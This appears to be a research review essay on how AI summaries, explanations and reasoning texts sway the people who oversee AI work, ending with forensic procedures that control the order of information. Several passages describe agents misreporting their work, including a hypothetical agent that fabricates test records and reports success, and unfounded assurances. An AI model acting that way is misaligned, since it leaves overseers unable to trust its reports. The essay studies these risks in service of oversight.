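Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of a product's reviews, beginning "Customers say". Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these summaries in a preregistered experiment with 278 people, reported in *First Impressions*. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product three times on two five-point scales, one for how they felt about it and one for how likely they were to buy it. They gave the first ratings after seeing the product's name, picture and description. They were then randomly assigned to see either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and rated the product again. Finally, they saw the other and rated the product a third time.

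Both sources came in a positive and a negative version. The researchers took Amazon's own summary and reversed its judgments, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus in an otherwise similar sentence. For the reviews, they picked either four- and five-star ones or one- and two-star ones and left out the stars. Every participant met all four combinations, so the summary contradicted the reviews for half of the products. The researchers measured each source's effect as:

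directional influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction

The direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. Someone who lowers a camera's rating from 4 to 2 after a negative summary scores 2, and someone who lowers it from 4 to 3 after a positive summary scores −1. The table gives the effect on attitudes that the study's statistical model implies for a person with an average earlier rating.

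| AI summary | Seen before the reviews | Seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A summary had more than twice as much effect when it came first, and the results for buying were similar (0.82 when the summary came first and 0.38 when it didn't). Negative summaries had far more effect than positive ones. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because people who already liked a product from its description had little room to raise their rating.

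The reviews moved people about equally whether they came before or after the summary. They influenced attitudes much more when they contradicted the summary. Disagreement added 0.67 points to the reviews' influence but only 0.08 points to the summary's. The 0.67 figure probably understates how well reviews correct a summary, because it includes people who saw the reviews before the summary.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgment and that only reviews can displace an existing anchor. The evidence for the effect of reviews is good, but the evidence for anchoring is weaker. If a summary were a true anchor, it would still influence the final rating after people had read the reviews. The main test instead compared how far ratings moved when each source appeared. Even without bias, we would expect a summary to move ratings more when it comes first, because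 people learn a lot from it if they have seen only a product description and much less if they have just read the reviews.

This is fairly encouraging for overseers, because the underlying evidence still had its full effect when people saw it second. But the experiment made everyone look at the reviews, and outside it many people may stop at the summary. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center report that Google users click on fewer links when an AI summary appears above the results.

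Participants may also have underestimated how much the summaries affected them. After each product, they ranked the description, summary and reviews by helpfulness, and they usually put the reviews first. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved the person's rating more than the reviews had, yet the person ranked the reviews higher. The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5% of cases. However, a shopper could know that the summary had changed her mind and still find the reviews more helpful because they gave details. This analysis was also not part of the registered plan. Still, it gives some reason to doubt an overseer who says that she read the AI's report but didn't let it affect her.

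Shopping for garbage bags is very different from oversight. A dog leash has no correct rating, so the experiment can't show that a summary made anyone's judgment less accurate. Four reviews also take only a minute or two to read, while hundreds of code files could take days. The experiment does isolate the effect of a summary's position, because the same summaries appeared in both places.

### When the AI makes its mistakes

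The order of an AI's successes and failures could also matter. People who first see it get several cases right may check later ones less carefully, as Nourani and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested whether this would undermine a method in which people improve a model by correcting its explanations. Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking where an image classifier had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

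In the first experiment, the model's box was right on 24 of the 40 photographs for every participant, but the order of the errors varied. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. In all three groups, participants' own boxes covered about three quarters of the face on average. Order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. There, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% for the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the researchers had updated the model in between. The model's record in the first session had no detectable effect on how often participants agreed with it in the second.

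Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects do not seriously hinder this way of correcting models, and that seems right for this task. Even if people had fixed every wrong box perfectly, their boxes would have overlapped the wrong ones by 12.5% on average, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. The actual overlap in the first experiment was 18%, so people mostly ignored the model when it was wrong.

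This doesn't contradict the shopping experiment. Everyone saw the box and the photograph together, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reading an AI's account before seeing the evidence. Also, nobody located a face without a box, so the boxes could have made everyone slightly less accurate. People could often see at a glance that a box was in the wrong place, but errors in a long report are rarely that easy to spot.

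### Correct answers with wrong explanations

An AI can give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 160 people who were learning to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. After a short test, participants classified 12 photographs with one of four kinds of help, then six more without help. They could open a description of each style while working with the AI.

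The AI's answer was always correct. The wrong explanations described features of another style, but the researchers chose only features visible in the photograph. Participants therefore could not catch the error by looking at the building, though they might by checking the style descriptions. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their answers.

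| Help from the AI | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI was never wrong, every mistake in the three groups with AI help came from someone overruling a correct answer. People did this on 14% of photographs when the explanation was wrong and 7.5% when it was correct, a significant difference. If anything, the wrong explanations pushed people away from a correct answer rather than into an AI's error, perhaps because some noticed that the reason didn't fit the style and so doubted the answer too. But people who saw no explanation overruled the AI on 12% of photographs, which is not significantly different from 14%. The gap may therefore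 be better evidence that correct explanations help than that wrong ones hurt.

Spitzer and colleagues also predicted that wrong explanations would leave people worse at the task once the AI was gone, but the data did not support this. They still describe a "misinformation effect" on people's later ability, partly because accuracy fell sharply among people shown wrong explanations when the help stopped. Accuracy fell almost exactly as sharply among people who had seen answers without explanations, as expected when people lose an AI whose answers are always right.

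The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers, though not significantly worse than people who had no AI. Similarly, if a coding agent fixed a bug but explained its cause incorrectly, the program would work, but the developer could look in the wrong place when a related bug appeared.

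This experiment isolates the effect of an explanation's correctness. It doesn't separate the effects of position, fluency and stated confidence. Because the advice was always right, it also can't show whether explanations stop people from catching an AI's mistakes.

### More agreement without better decisions

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied people who did have to decide when the AI was wrong. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 real proposals to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The same researchers' earlier paper on what appears to be this experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), lists 72 experts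 and 156 "community screeners", so press descriptions of all 228 as experienced evaluators slightly overstate the group's experience.

People agreed with the AI 54% of the time when they had not seen its recommendation and about 75% of the time when they had, with or without a rationale. These figures come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology company Okoone's summary of the research. Lane and colleagues report that rationales increased compliance further. If Okoone's figures are right, that increase must have been small or confined to certain decisions. It seems to have occurred mainly when the AI recommended rejection.

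Lane and colleagues judged the evaluators' decisions against those of a panel of four experts. They found that both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, and that the rationales added no further improvement. In a newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The versions differ on whether the rationales cancelled the benefit of the AI's advice or only failed to add to it, but the rationales did not help in either.

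The rationales changed which mistakes people made. Evaluators who read them rejected more proposals that the panel would have passed, and Wright quotes the researchers as saying that these errors rose "substantially", without giving a rate. Okoone adds that the same evaluators passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. This looks more like a stricter standard for passing proposals than a reduced ability to tell good ones from bad. The extra caution might suit a bank screening for fraud, but it could lead a competition for unusual ideas to reject its best entrant. It is also hard to know how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the panel's opinion is only a substitute for knowing which early-stage ideas will succeed.

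In both this experiment and the one with shoppers, the AI had the most influence when it was negative. A coding agent's report on its own work usually favours approval, so it may sway a release manager less than these results first suggest, although a manager who wants to ship the product could be easier to persuade.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with AI help. In some situations, adding explanations to the AI's recommendations appeared to do more harm than good.

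### Do people read the explanations?

An explanation can't help people notice an error if they don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people sometimes pay explanations little attention. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of each student's grades, debts and family background. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown by highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a passage of text.

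In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect answer. The researchers meant this to catch people who weren't trying, and 87% of those tested missed or ignored it. In nearly half of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation.

Yet most of these people seem to have been trying. They did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory study, and those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds. They probably skipped the explanation because they saw no need for it. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone tested had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across the whole study, people made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them.

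That saves time, but it makes an overseer least likely to read the explanation when she and the AI have made the same mistake, and the explanation may then contain the only remaining clue to it.

When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could partly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the AI.

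People sometimes have a motive to avoid an AI's explanations. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants overrode its profitable recommendations more often. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so participants seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact and not just extra reading. A release manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might have the same reason not to ask how an agent tested its code.

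### Is it the fluent writing or the confident tone?

Adding a rationale to a recommendation gives the reader more information and more text, and that text may be fluent and confident. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. This fits the idea that people take coherent writing as a sign of good reasoning. But each proposal had its own rationale, and a plainly weak proposal is easier to criticise persuasively, so evaluators may have been swayed partly by the strength of the case.

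Spillner and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of an explanation's form from that of its content, because their text, bar chart and highlighting all showed which facts had most influenced the AI's answer. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. With text, these people switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The text evidently made them more willing to follow the AI but did little to help them tell when they should. People who had used AI before were more selective, switching 51% of the time when it was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong.

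However, the people who saw text or bar charts took part in a later round than those who saw highlighting or no explanation, and the researchers had changed the AI in between. Some of the difference could therefore come from which cases each AI got wrong. The estimate for text is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. And a paragraph differs from a bar chart in much more than fluency, including how long it takes to read.

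*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its 320 participants predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw the facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, and all groups saw the same predictions.

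Persuasive writing doesn't seem to be the main problem, since persuasive explanations didn't lead people to follow the AI more often than neutral ones did. Neutral explanations increased how often people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a slightly smaller effect, which fell just short of significance. The increase tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, which included exaggerated and manipulative language that may have put readers off.

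None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, each extra time a person follows the AI either corrects a mistake or causes one. The two seem to have been about equally common here, which would explain why accuracy didn't change significantly. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came on questions the AI got wrong. People who saw only the AI's predictions were better at following the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

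So having an explanation at all may matter more than how persuasive it is. Fluency could still have played a part, because even the neutral explanations came from GPT-4o and presumably read smoothly. The styles may also have differed in which facts they stressed and how confident they sounded. A better test would give people the same claims in smooth and clumsy prose.

Stated confidence is the least settled of the possible causes because none of these experiments varied it alone. Researchers could test it by giving two groups reports that are identical except that one concludes the code is safe to release and the other that it is probably safe. This matters because agents can sound certain about work they haven't done. In the report on the payments service, the false assurance "not a sample" may do more to satisfy a manager than good prose does.

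### Explanations that make an error easy to see

Some explanations do reduce overreliance. In a set of experiments that Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) summarises, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked online workers to find the way out of mazes. An AI suggested an exit, which was sometimes wrong. Workers saw the suggestion alone or with one of several explanations:

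- written turn-by-turn directions
- the AI's route in red on the maze
- a red route that stopped where it hit a wall
- a route that changed from red to blue at the wall

The written directions didn't reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. The marked routes reduced it when they showed the AI's path running into a wall, and they worked better the more obvious the collision was. They helped most in the hardest mazes and had no effect in easy ones, where workers could find the exit just as quickly themselves.

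Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Two further experiments support this. Workers were willing to give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder, and they valued a simple explanation more than a complicated one. When the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers, overreliance fell. (Chan's lenders also responded to money, but their bonus rewarded repayment, and it made them look less.)

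This may explain why explanations helped so little elsewhere. Checking a rationale for rejecting a start-up's proposal means reading the proposal and thinking about its prospects, which is the work the rationale was supposed to save. The wrong explanations of architecture mentioned only features that were in the photograph, so looking at the building wouldn't reveal the error. In the maze, by contrast, anyone can see when a line crosses a wall.

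An agent's written account of a code review is more like the turn-by-turn directions, because a manager would have to repeat much of the review to verify it. A list of the 221 files with the 46 unopened ones in red would be more like the coloured route, provided that a separate program, not the agent, compiled it from the log. The manager could see in a few seconds which files the agent hadn't opened, but she would still have to open them to find the faulty account balance.

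## Are people who check the work of AI systems swayed in the same way?

Most people in the experiments so far used an AI to help with their own tasks, such as choosing a camera or escaping from a maze. An overseer has to judge the AI, often on a subject where it is more capable than she is. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this situation, which are the most direct test so far of whether an AI's answer sways the people checking it.

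### Questioning a chatbot that is usually right

In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated how likely they thought each option was, questioned a chatbot, typically for several minutes and without other sources, and then stated the probabilities again. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and suggested ways to expose its mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking the same thing differently. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, although one passage of the paper names GPT-4. It had answered 75% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and every participant received three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not.

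People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's direct answers. That shortfall was statistically significant.

Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's answer in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability a person gives to the answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20. On average, people's log-odds rose by 1.51 when the chatbot's answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. With those shifts, someone who began undecided would end up 82% sure of a right answer and 69% sure of a wrong one. So people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still swayed them considerably.

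The published counts allow a rough estimate of how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 192 people saw one wrong answer, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up rejecting it. For overall accuracy to be 71%, people must have been right on about 82% of the other questions, which means they rejected about 18% of the chatbot's right answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they were weak at spotting errors, and a c of about 0.6, so they were also reluctant to reject answers.

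Even the 37.5% overstates how often people worked out the correct answer by questioning the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to the correct answer itself, so the person only had to follow it. In 12 others, the person had learned nothing useful, had apparently entered the wrong option by accident, had already known the answer or had broken the rules by asking elsewhere. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, people drew contradictions out of the chatbot or pieced the answer together from its replies. This worked because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, and people would find far fewer contradictions in a system that made consistent errors or was competently deceptive.

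People may have done worse on the questions the chatbot got wrong than they would have alone. If their first guesses were as accurate on those questions as on the others, the conversation lowered their scores by about 17 points on the questions the chatbot got wrong and raised them by about 27 points on the rest.

### Reading the arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments that the chatbot had written, one for each option. This is a one-round version of debate.

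| Group | Move towards the chatbot's answer (log-odds) | Final accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1.60 | 69% | 0.329 |
| Both arguments, then conversation | 1.07 | 73% | 0.376 |

The arguments clearly weakened the pull. Someone who knew only that the chatbot was right 75% of the time should move by 1.10, which is almost exactly what the second group did, while the first group moved further than the chatbot's record justified. (Nobody had told participants the 75% figure, though, and the conversations gave them some evidence of their own.)

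People who read both arguments also did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, apparently without doing worse on the others. The chatbot got a quarter of the questions wrong, so if the whole four-point gap in overall accuracy came from those questions, accuracy on them would have risen by about 16 points. But this analysis was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

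The same group's stated probabilities were worse, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what was true (lower is better). People in the conversation-only group were more confident in a chatbot that was usually right, so their confidence was mostly justified. Recchia and colleagues warn that this advantage may disappear with a less reliable system. An employer who mainly wants errors caught might also accept worse probabilities from people who catch more of them.

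Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no difference. This was a weak test of whether money helps, because the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the person's questioning would do at least ten points better on other questions, and nobody earned it.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

A few minutes with a chatbot allows only a limited check, so the second study gave people more time, better pay and internet access. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers who had done a shorter version of the task reliably, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first probability and then read an answer with a supporting argument by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They then gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final probability.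 Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. The pattern held among the 39 people in a second wave, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of research questions and 73% with it. Each person spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and did no better than someone who copied GPT-4.

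Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. A long answer contains many claims, and a person who finds support for some of them may become more confident in the conclusion. For example, a reader might confirm that an answer states a rule of contract law correctly but miss that it applies the rule to the wrong party.

Another possible explanation is that easily found web pages are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, since it learned from much of the same web that the participants searched. In that case, even an unbiased researcher would grow more confident in the wrong answer. Telling these explanations apart requires people who research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people did this, with 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else. But the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random, and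 reported only their overall accuracy. If GPT-4's answers help people on some questions and hurt them on others, these effects could cancel out in the average. The study therefore shows that research often failed to undo the influence of a wrong answer, but not how much of people's final confidence came from reading that answer first.

The ten people's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points among those who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, but one would expect a narrow spread if most people rely on the same answer, because everyone who copies it scores 75%. An employer who asks five such people to check an AI's answer may get far fewer than five independent opinions.

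GPT-4's lists of research questions did not help. People who had one moved just as far towards wrong answers as those who didn't, and less far towards right ones. They were also about two points less accurate in the first wave, although the difference disappeared in the second. The quality of the lists may be partly to blame, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

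### Why an earlier experiment was more encouraging

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model did better than either the model alone or unaided people, both on hard factual questions and on questions about a long text. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find out how people had done this.

On the factual questions, people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly, averaging 4.5 when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. A person can outscore the model this way without finding any errors by questioning it, just as the reviewer who overruled a 75%-accurate AI only when she was certain scored 77.5%. The advantage would shrink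 as models improved, because there would be fewer questions that a person could answer and the model could not.

The message counts cannot prove this. People probably ask more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so wrong answers would come with longer conversations even if asking questions helped. The explanation also does not fit the questions about a long text, where conversations were equally long whether people were right or wrong. People may have contributed a different skill on those questions, such as reading closely.

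### Older models and newer tests

The models in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies date from 2023, and current ones are far more accurate, which makes the same standard of checking more harmful. If people still rejected 37.5% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, but the AI was right 95% of the time, their final accuracy would be about 80% (0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.375), 15 points lower than if they accepted every answer. In practice, people would presumably learn to reject fewer answers, but then they would probably catch even fewer errors.

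No one seems to have run a direct replication with a current model. The nearest recent experiment is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which people and weaker AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

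This result is more encouraging than the first study's result for two opposing arguments, but it shows only that people improved on what they believed beforehand. It does not establish that judging a debate beats copying the AI. A debate also gives each answer an advocate, whereas an overseer often knows or can guess which answer the AI favours. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than by hearing a modern frontier model argue for the answer it preferred.

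### Correcting an AI's entries

Much checking of AI work is more routine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and marked an entry for each, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533", as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had prepared the entries by hand to control the errors. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong entry.

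Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they marked an entry as wrong. They flagged fewer entries, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before rejecting an entry, without making them worse at telling correct entries from incorrect ones. A release manager who has to justify every rejection in writing, but not every approval, may become more lenient in the same way.

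The first three entries were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, but this had no lasting effect on how they treated the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either judged each entry separately or already had opinions about AI that three examples could not change. A performance bonus made no meaningful difference either.

People's attitudes to AI did matter. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than people who were more favourable to it, but also flagged more correct entries as wrong. Sceptics were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

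But most of the scored entries were wrong, which favours suspicious people. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong entries and 30% of right ones, and an enthusiast rejects 70% and 20%. Both have a d′ of about 1.4, so they are equally good at telling right entries from wrong ones. The sceptic is more accurate when four entries in seven are wrong, by about 76% to 74%, but the enthusiast is more accurate when only one in twenty is wrong, by 79.5% to 70.5%. An organisation that hired sceptics to check a good AI system might therefore catch more errors but have less accurate records.

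How often people caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on anything the researchers varied between groups. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were on the screen. This is discouraging for oversight because the errors that matter most in an expert's work are often of that kind. But nobody in the experiment extracted the figures without seeing the AI's entry first. The people who missed those errors might have made the same mistakes on their own, so the experiment cannot show how far the entries swayed them.

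### Four readers of one AI critique

A small trial of a new way to review scientific papers hints that an AI critique might also make reviewers' opinions more alike. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a rating. Four researchers then read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the bar for acceptance and 6 is just above. The conference's own four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

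Wang, Spinde and colleagues say one possible explanation is that the long list of strengths and weaknesses anchored everyone near the borderline. That would make the ratings less independent, and a conference asks four people partly to learn whether they disagree. Only two of the four opened the paper itself, so the others' ratings depended entirely on what ChatGPT mentioned.

Four people can show very little, however. If four new ratings were drawn at random from the original 3, 6, 6 and 8, allowing repeats, they would all fall within a point of each other about 7% of the time with no AI involved. The true chance may well be higher, because the researchers picked this paper partly for its reviewers' unusual disagreement, and new reviewers would probably have disagreed less anyway. The two groups were also different people, and the original reviewers finalized their ratings after hearing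 the paper's authors respond. A fair test would give many papers to two randomly chosen sets of reviewers and show an AI critique to only one set.

When the researchers later asked ChatGPT to rate the paper based on the same critique, it gave an 8. So if the critique did anchor the readers, it didn't simply draw them to ChatGPT's rating.

### A model's account of its own work

So far the AI has mostly supplied an answer or an opinion. Many current systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers propose that overseers monitor this reasoning. To do so, overseers would need to understand what the text shows about how the model reached its answer.

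*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy and colleagues, 2025) compared people's interpretations of a model's reasoning text with how the model actually used that text, and found that the two did not match. A reader may build a convincing story around one passage while overlooking another that critically affected what the model did next. An overseer could therefore read every line carefully and still be wrong about why the model did something.

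An AI's reasoning can also persuade people without helping them judge whether its answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could not check an AI's solutions. Seeing the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. This resembles Marusich and colleagues' finding that explanations increased agreement with an AI but not accuracy. The 2026 result applies most clearly to overseers who cannot easily check an answer, because those who can have other evidence to rely on.

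Asking overseers which format they prefer may not solve the problem. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested 50 people on reasoning in different formats, some of it with planted errors. The formats people liked did not reliably help them check the work. Some preferred formats led to false alarms on correct reasoning, or to high trust and little willingness to verify.

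An account can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose an agent cannot find the customer records it needs for a test, makes up sample records instead, and reports that the test passed. The statement is true, and nothing in it would prompt the release manager to ask about the missing records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports mention only about one action in eleven, so she can't treat every omission as suspicious either.

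Training on human approval can make this worse, because it can reward a model for being persuasive as well as right. Recchia and colleagues did not train their models to persuade the people checking them, and they agree that doing so would make the test harder.

### AI judges can become too suspicious

Organisations increasingly use one AI system to check another, and an account of the work can affect AI judges differently from human ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations that met either all of a customer's requirements or all but one. The judges always saw the customer reviews that revealed any problem. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that the recommending system had supposedly made. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But when the reviews did not identify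 which restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 60% of those with a detailed one.

The account made the judges more suspicious, whereas the people in the false-trust experiment became more accepting. Two of the five models, both from Anthropic, barely changed. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. Neither result can replace an experiment on people, and Chen and colleagues had no human judges for comparison.

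### From checking answers to judging conduct

There is direct evidence that a usually reliable AI can sway the people checking it towards its wrong answers, and that online research does not reliably undo this effect. This evidence comes from questions with two options and a known answer. Recchia and colleagues are more concerned about an overseer who must decide whether to believe a powerful model's claim that it shares its developers' goals. They reasonably expect the same bias there, but their participants judged claims about surgery and contracts, not a model's claims about itself.

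The release manager's case also rests partly on analogy. She judges a long piece of work with the help of a report by the agent that did it, and both may be wrong in ways that nobody has listed as options. None of these experiments gave people an agent's report and the full log, then measured whether they approved faulty work more often than people who had only the log. None tested an overseer's memory either. The agent's summary might replace some of what the release manager remembers from a log she read days earlier, but the evidence for that still comes from witnesses and readers of police reports.

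## Which procedures protect an overseer's judgment, and what they cost

Organisations that use AI agents have to decide now how people will review the agents' work, although nobody has run the relevant experiments. They can borrow procedures from fingerprint laboratories and hospitals, where people often judge evidence that comes with someone else's opinion. Some of these procedures delay showing the overseer the AI's account, while others let her read it but are meant to make her check it. Nearly all take staff time, and some also lead her to reject good advice.

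### Controlling the order of information

In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how outside influences reached the examiners. A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners then compared it with the Madrid print without first analysing each one alone. They also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

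Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent such mistakes. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing any prints to compare it with. A 2008 version let examiners revise that analysis afterwards as much as they liked, as long as they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) argues that this is too loose, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it.

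They proposed that examiners also state how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. Examiners could fairly easily revise a feature they had called doubtful. Revising one they had called certain might require a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it. A laboratory could also cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

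An expanded version from 2021 covers work that involves no comparison, such as examining a crime scene. Someone rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 for how biasing, how subjective and how irrelevant it is. Examiners see low-scoring items first and high-scoring items late or never. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet and suggested ratings. A fellow examiner's opinion of the same prints gets 4 for biasing power and the full 5 for irrelevance, because a verifier is supposed to reach an independent view. Applied to the Mayfield case, their advice gives roughly this sequence:

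1. An examiner analyses the Madrid print alone and records the result.
2. A colleague runs the database search, shuffles the candidates and removes their rankings and similarity scores.
3. The examiner compares the print with the shuffled candidates and records a conclusion.
4. The examiner sees the rankings and scores, and has to document and justify any change of mind.
5. A second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion.

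Nobody tells either examiner about the watch list.

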